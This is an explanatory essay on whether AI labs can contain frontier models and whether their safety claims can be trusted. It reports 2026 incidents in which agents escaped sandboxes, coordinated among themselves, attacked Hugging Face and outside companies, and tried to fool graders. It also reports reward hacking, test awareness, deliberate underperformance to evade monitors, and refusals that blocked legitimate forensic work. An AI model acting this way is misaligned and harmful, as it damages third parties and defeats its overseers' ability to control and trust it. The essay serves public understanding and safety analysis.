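# Should AI companies build systems they cannot fully contain, and can their own safety claims be trusted?

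## How frontier models are built, tested and sold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. They answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train them. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind division; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay per use to run the models in their own software. Google and Meta can also draw on advertising income. All the labs spend heavily on computing power long before a model brings in any income.

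During 2026 several of these systems acted outside the limits their developers had set. The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Such episodes led people to ask whether anyone should build a system without proof that they can contain it. They also drew attention to the evidence on safety, most of which the public gets from the firms that sell the systems. Both matters depend on how companies build, test and sell a model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published a running account of the last month before the model's release on September 3, 2026.

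### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

A model begins with pre-training, in which engineers have a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. After each guess, an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. Over many repetitions the network picks up languages, facts and programming, but nobody has written down what it can do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* that developers are "sort of growing" a model and cannot design specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software.

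The company alone decides whether to start pre-training and whether to continue. The main hazard at this stage is not knowing what the model can do. A skill that nobody aimed for, such as finding security flaws, can develop as the model gets better at programming, and the developer discovers it only by testing. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos in March 2026 through a data leak, when Fortune (2026) quoted a draft blog post in which Anthropic described the unreleased system as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Even after release, companies disclose little about this stage. In its section on training data, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, stating that they were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

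Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI's reasoning models learn this way to write out a long chain of thought, or working notes, before they answer, to try different strategies and to recognise mistakes. This stage also does much to turn a model that produces text into a useful agent, such as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, Codex reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

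Scores imperfectly measure what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing the task. A coding agent, for example, might alter the tests instead of repairing the program. This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists it with deception and unauthorised access among the behaviours that become more dangerous as models become more capable. Training also poses a more immediate danger because the agent runs code on real computers, and a mistake in containing it can affect other people's machines months before the model is sold.

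OpenAI acknowledged in that post, dated August 18, that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. It then described a new system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, a large expense that is some evidence OpenAI takes the problem seriously. But everyone who responds to these alarms works for OpenAI, and the public learned of the earlier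 gap because the company chose to publish it.

### Testing against a safety framework

Before a lab lets a model out, it tests how much harm the model could do and how the model tends to behave.

Capability tests matter most because of safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities require which protections. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for computer attacks is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

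On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, it was no longer in doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A model can score well on a public test because the answers were in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. These later results are hard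 to explain as memorised answers.

Alignment means making a system behave as its developers and users intend, so that it does not try to exceed its limits. OpenAI does this partly by training models on many examples of how its Model Spec, a written description of proper behaviour, applies in practice. In one test of whether this training has carried over, the model is doing an office task when it meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, which it should respect. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 19% for Astra.

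OpenAI built that check after Astra had finished training, so the model had not trained on it, and the improvement deserves some weight, as does the remaining fifth. The barriers were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outer safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. In another test, modelled on the July attack, Astra never went after the planted targets, while Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of the hardest cases. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. It also found that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

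Developers invite some outsiders to test models at this stage. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test Astra's capabilities. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, measured how often instructions hidden in documents or web pages could make the model take harmful actions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Such arrangements give a few specialists real knowledge of a model before customers have it, but no vote on whether to release it.

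### Use inside the company

Labs use their models for their own purposes before they sell them. This is called internal deployment, and the term also covers models that are never released to the public. OpenAI's employees use Codex to write the company's software, and Astra was to take over part of that work. After the July attack, OpenAI began requiring models to pass alignment tests before internal use. Use was then restricted for a period before staff could use a model widely as a coding agent.

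To forecast how Astra would behave, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with it in place of Sol. Automated labelling flagged about 53% fewer cases of more serious misbehaviour with Astra than with Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes wider permissions than the job required, though OpenAI describes such behaviour as very rare overall. Such lapses matter more inside an AI lab than in an ordinary office because of the systems an assistant there can reach.

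Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that an AI system that does much of the work inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. This could happen even if the model had no customers, as long as it had wide access and staff relied on it. Both access and reliance tend to increase as models improve.

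Ordinary oversights also happen before a model is released, or in channels the public never sees. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters were missing from conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the fault itself in its August 14 risk report.

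That report also revealed a model, called "Model 2", that Anthropic had no plans to sell. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that staff used it "heavily", together with the company's Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

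The size of the model's lead depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, reports that the model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capability it led by only 1.5 points, which he equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that the model is specialised for internal work, though he thinks Anthropic might also have held it back because it seemed too dangerous or because releasing it could speed up rivals. Anthropic said in its risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

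The episode shows that a lab can have a stronger model than any it sells, and use it daily for some time before anyone outside hears of it. The report described the situation on July 15 but was published a month later. Nothing in this suggests that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous model, and Mowshowitz, often a severe critic, credits the company with disclosing a good deal that it did not have to.

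That timing followed Anthropic's own policy, which the company calls voluntary. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also issue a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, must also approve if the case for proceeding rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that a reader could not judge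 its conclusions. The trust may ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### Release and the system card

Releasing a model adds the risk of misuse by people the developer does not employ and cannot fully vet. It also increases the number of tasks in which the model might go wrong by itself. OpenAI therefore released Astra with its strongest hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers, and extended to customers monitoring similar to what it had used on its own staff's agents. OpenAI again made the release decision itself, judging under its own framework that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

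Developers release a model with a system card, a document that reports their tests. The Astra card covers a typical range, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help), medical advice and the alignment results above. Developers sometimes revise these cards after release. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the passages on the limits of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it corrected health scores that a faulty configuration had distorted. In June 2026, Anthropic revised the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of a single model, changing the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the text (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies log such changes openly, but anyone who used the Astra card on launch day to decide whether to trust the model read a less cautious account than the current one.

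Release is also when most independent researchers can first run the model themselves. By then the company has made its decisions about training and internal use.

### Who is in a position to estimate the danger

Axios's description of the labs as racing ahead with "no required oversight" is close to true of US federal law, but California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both place reporting duties on large developers. Even with these laws, officials often have to ask companies for information. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar was still pressing Anthropic to explain which of its security incidents it had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

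Access to a lab's private material can change what an outsider is able to conclude. Anthropic gave some to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when METR reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk may still have been very low. Few people outside the company had as much information on which to base such a criticism.

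Whether a lab should take the next step with a model depends on how dangerous that step is. The people best placed to estimate the danger can read the training logs and use models that nobody else has, and they mostly work for companies that profit from going ahead. Hindustan Times, in *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, reports that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 and that OpenAI announced its own filing less than two weeks later. These employees' estimates may be honest and even correct, but outsiders judging whether a company should proceed have to start with the company's own figures.

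## What containment means and what could prove it

Containment means keeping an AI system's actions and effects within limits its developer has set, whatever the system tries to do. Most of the difficulty is in enforcing those limits when the system tries to exceed them. If a developer tells a coding agent to stay off the internet but leaves it a working connection, the agent is not contained, even if it behaves well and never goes online. An agent that tries to connect every hour and finds every route blocked is contained, at least so far, but its behavior is a reason for concern.

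Both developers could truthfully report a month without an escape. The one with the open connection has learned something about how its agent behaves, but the month didn't test its containment because the agent never tried to get past it. A count of escapes alone therefore leaves out much of what an outsider would want to know. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about OpenAI's incident rules in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, where he says he wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even when something prevents it.

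Alignment concerns what the system tries to do, and developers treat it as separate from containment. In August OpenAI listed monitoring, alignment and containment side by side. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that monitoring detects bad behaviour and helps staff respond, alignment makes such behaviour less likely, and security measures limit what the system can reach. Monitoring adds to containment only if it stops an action before the effects cross the limit, for example before data leave the system.

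Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Unlike containment, safeguards against misuse target people who want harmful help. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that OpenAI deliberately weakened the cyber safeguards on the models it was testing in July, while the public versions had stronger ones. Removing a model's refusals doesn't weaken the barriers around it, but those barriers then have to contain a model that is much better at hacking. Restricted release, as with Astra's strongest hacking abilities, limits who can use a model, but it cannot contain one during training, before anyone outside has access.

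The developer sets the limits, so calling a system "contained" means little unless we know those limits. For example, a company that permits its agents to do almost anything will have very few containment failures, because few actions would break its rules.

### Unproven, failed or impossible

People arguing over whether AI labs should continue often confuse three different situations. In the first, containment is unproven. Nobody has seen the system escape, but there is no good evidence that it can't. More evidence could settle the question either way.

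If a system escapes even once, the claim that its enclosure can contain it is false. The July attack on Hugging Face disproved that claim for OpenAI's test environment. Whether a repaired environment would hold is unknown until someone tests it. OpenAI concluded from the attack that developers should not rely on sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off environment) alone for highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, also describes training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach.

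Some people make the much stronger claim that containment is impossible in principle. If they are right, neither repairs nor tests can help, and the only decision left is whether to build the system at all. An escape does not prove this claim. The best-known argument for it comes from mathematics.

### The argument from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) represent a superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people, as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The second condition matters because sealing the machine in a metal cage that blocks all signals would prevent the harm, but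 its owners would also lose the benefits.

Such a strategy needs a checker, which the paper calls Harm(R, D), that gives the right answer in finite time for every possible program and input. The proof that no such checker exists rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no procedure can solve it for all programs.

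1. Assume that the checker Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which nothing can do. So Harm does not exist.

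Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any other program, receive any such program as part of its input, and take at least one harmful action.

The proof is valid, but it applies to a checker that must give a correct answer for every possible program. A developer needs an answer about only one system, which may be easier to get. For example, no method can determine whether each possible program will stop, but a program that prints a single word and ends clearly will. The paper acknowledges that engineers use formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program has some stated property, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. But it argues that these methods suit only very restricted programs. A superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change would, on this argument, have to take in the whole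 state of the world, and restricting it enough to verify it would defeat the purpose of building it.

This answer omits two options. First, a checker could be allowed to answer "don't know", and the developer could treat that as a refusal. Because of undecidability, the checker would then block some harmless actions, making the machine less useful, but the size of that loss does not follow from the theorem. Second, a developer could prove something about the enclosure rather than the model's program. Whether a computer has a physical link to an outside network does not depend on what it is calculating. People still have to read the machine's output, though, and the paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that even a minimal channel of communication cannot be fully safe.

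The paper's example of how hard particular cases can be now shows that hard cases can be settled. A busy beaver is a simple abstract machine that writes as many symbols as it can before stopping. In 2016 there were about 40 machines with only five states that mathematicians believed would run forever but could not prove would do so. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

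So far nobody has produced a comparable proof for a frontier model, and the reply to Alfonseca and colleagues does not supply one. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem rules out a universal checker that guarantees zero risk, so no single AI could certify every other. But they point out that people run billions of ordinary programs every day without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. For the systems that labs are training now, the practical question is how low a risk the evidence can support, and most of that evidence comes from testing.

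### What clean test runs can show

Suppose a lab runs an agent n times and it never escapes. If every run has the same probability p of an escape, and the runs are independent of one another, the probability of a completely clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3. So 100 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below about one in a thousand. A lab needs about three million clean runs to claim a rate below one in a million.

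Few tests are that large. Even if Astra had behaved perfectly in all of the roughly 54,000 internal tasks that OpenAI replayed, the bound would have been only about one in 18,000. Time is also short. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Axios that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get five days. Fitting three million one-hour runs into five days would require running 25,000 at once. Each time the developer retrains the model, the model also changes somewhat, so the earlier runs become weaker evidence of how it will behave.

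The 3/n rule also assumes that test runs are independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose a lab reaches three million runs by repeating 1,000 tasks 3,000 times each. If the task largely determines whether the agent tries to escape, the repetitions add almost nothing. The lab in effect has 1,000 observations and can claim only that fewer than about 0.3% of tasks lead to an escape. That limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. In July, OpenAI replayed sessions in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, and a new monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. Such a replay is good evidence that a fix works on known failures, but it cannot show how many unknown ones remain.

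Tests are even weaker evidence if the system can recognise them. If an agent detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, only a tenth of the runs show how it behaves in ordinary use. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate after n clean runs then rises from about 3/n to about 30/n. If it detects every test, it will pass them all however it behaves in ordinary use, so a clean record is no evidence of safety. The lab will not usually know what share of tests the agent detects.

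Current models show signs of this problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Astra hides more of its reasoning in some safety tests when told it is being monitored. Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. An Anthropic model that broke into another company's systems had written in its reasoning that it was "fairly confident that it's a simulated internet". A developer who wants to rely on tests has to show that the model's behaviour does not depend on whether it believes it is being monitored or tested.

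Deliberate attacks on an enclosure can be more informative than ordinary runs. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through security boundaries. These attempts are not a random sample of everyday work, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them. If they all fail, the developer has good reason to think the enclosure holds against attackers of that strength. It has less reason to think the enclosure will hold against the next model, which will probably be stronger.

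David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he quit, has argued that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he also said the company's habit of finding problems after release "guarantees periodic failures". Such failures can happen even with a very reliable system.

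If a company runs 200,000 agent tasks a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking containment, it should expect a failure every five days on average, or 73 a year. To bring this down to one per decade, it would need a failure rate of about one in 730 million, and demonstrating that rate by direct testing would take more than two billion runs without a failure. Most failures might be trivial. Even at 73 failures a year, if only one in 10,000 did serious damage, the company could expect a serious one about every 137 years. But the share of failures that are serious is the hardest of these numbers to measure, because serious failures may be too rare to count.

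Developers can try to avoid these enormous numbers of tests by combining safeguards. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million. A few thousand tests of each barrier would then provide much of the evidence needed. But a single configuration error might disable both barriers, and an agent clever enough to get past one may well be clever enough to get past the other. A lab that multiplies failure rates to reach one in a million therefore has to show that the barriers fail independently.

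### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

The same difficulty affects every very small estimate of risk. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters to anyone making a decision is:

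P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, and it is the only one of these terms that the report estimates. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

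The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Ord and colleagues applied it in 2008 to the debate over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, many at far higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

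An analysis of this kind had already supported the safety report for an earlier American collider, the RHIC. It used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, which is far higher than the estimated risk. The argument did contain a mistake, which the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years by the time they corrected the analysis.

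The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a better safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate at once. Any that did not evaporate would, they argued, be unlikely to lose their electric charge and become dangerous. If both arguments failed, they pointed out that black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the gap left by the one before. But with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a generous one-in-10,000 chance that the whole argument was flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

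Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 in spoken remarks at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is much larger than the estimate itself.

Here is how the formula might work for an AI lab, again with invented numbers. The lab argues that a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious damage outside the company. An outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 2% chance of damage if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Ten times as much testing might let the lab lower its estimate to one in ten million, but the total would hardly change. Halving the chance of a flaw would cut the total almost in half.

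A 5% chance of a flaw is plausible. OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's bioweapon filters both had gaps, so any safety argument that assumed either protection worked fully would have been unsound, however good the rest of its statistics were. Similar errors have occurred in harder sciences. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

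The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong in some unknown way. Nobody can measure it, and people will tend to choose a number that suits them. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid every action, even though no argument that an action is harmless is ever certain. Their example is dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world and looks no more dangerous than not dropping it. This reasoning does not extend to a frontier model with hacking abilities.

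The formula is most useful against a developer who says that the danger is negligible. If the estimated risk is already 10%, a small chance of error in the argument barely changes it. Evan Hubinger, who works on the safety of Anthropic's models, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, so the usual puzzles about minute chances of enormous harm do not apply. With estimates like Hubinger's, the question becomes whether anyone may take such a risk.

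### Safety cases and OpenAI's proposal

A safety case sets out the whole argument for a system's safety so that others can look for flaws. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their history in safety-critical industries. A safety case for a training run might begin with the claim that the run will not affect any computer outside the lab, divide it into smaller claims about the model, the enclosure and the monitoring, and attach evidence to each. Readers can then see which claims the conclusion depends on, which is difficult with a long list of test scores.

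On September 29, 2026, shortly after pausing training of its most capable models, OpenAI proposed that developers write such a case before running reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the developer would have to address.

- **Alignment:** the developer reviews its data and graders so that training does not reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block the run.
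- **Containment:** it repeatedly attacks its own enclosure, using versions of the model taken from the training run, and closes the gaps it finds.
- **Monitoring:** it watches the agents live with a system that catches as many harmful actions as possible and can pause the run before harm occurs.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. They also call for evidence of good practice at least as much as evidence of safety. A lab could conscientiously clean its data and try to break its own containment, and still have a model that escapes.

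Senior people at the developer would judge the safety case. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews. This is stricter than the arrangement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But the three vetoes are separate checks only to the extent that their holders judge independently, and all three would work for the same company and read the same document. Whether outsiders should have a say is a separate dispute.

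In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. It also signed agreements with outside assessors whose work would complement them. The plans of one assessor, Apollo Research, give an idea of what the smaller claims look like. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests fail to elicit subversion, that models have never attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, a clean record in tests or internal use is much less reassuring, because successful subversion might have gone undetected.

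OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings its own emergent complexity. Mowshowitz thinks that the full list, properly implemented, would be "miles ahead" of current practice. But he doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusts arguments that work by enumerating risks. Such an argument can reach the wrong conclusion even when every item on the list is in order, because the danger may be something nobody thought to include.

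Someone must also decide how much evidence is enough. In September, OpenAI called for international standards and suggested they could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Until such definitions exist, a company that approves its own safety case also chooses the standard it has to meet.

Altman and Brockman have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that they did not settle who would enforce this. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first such level to focus on how well people can monitor the models, citing its own finding that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable. A developer would therefore have to produce its best evidence of control just as that evidence was becoming harder to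 get.

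## The containment failures of 2026 and how they became public

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and said it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. The admission led Anthropic to search its own test records, and it found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic notified them on July 27. The next day, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been trying to get malicious code into a stranger's software.

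In each case, whoever ran the agents published an account, and outsiders rely heavily on that account. Other incidents have received far less attention. METR had already documented dozens of them across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes a training run on May 8 in which the company unintentionally set an agent an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it had no permitted way to reach. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to get online. Within a week, agents that were supposed to work alone had begun leaving each other notes in a shared internal service. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the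 forbidden connections.

A month later, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. An alert on June 27 led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the service late on July 4. OpenAI then found the break-in, took the service offline and closed the gaps it knew of. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

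ExploitGym gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices. The report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

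Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without using the flaws. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their method, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, including faking records of their actions. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents would have passed if they had just submitted the flags.

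OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that the agents were searching for ready-made solutions. METR's figures are consistent with both motives. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, an automated analysis found that roughly 60% were mainly trying to learn about the grader and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work, though METR had little time to check that analysis. The difference matters because a stolen answer spoils one test result, whereas a method for deceiving graders could spoil all the results a developer uses to judge whether a model is safe.

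Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

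Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Even so, the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and advise users to change their access tokens. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards against misuse blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers.

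On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents that had gained extensive control over parts of its research systems. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

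OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. In July it described a pre-release model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By late August it was describing an internal research prototype, comparable in scale to Sol, that it had never intended to release. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the later one makes the episode sound further removed from anything customers would use.

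### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs ended in a break-in, four of them at the same organisation. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment.

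The four runs at one organisation did the most serious damage. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped because of this. Twice it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

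In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner at a security company. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

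By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had held the records since the runs took place, the earliest of which was in April. It acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

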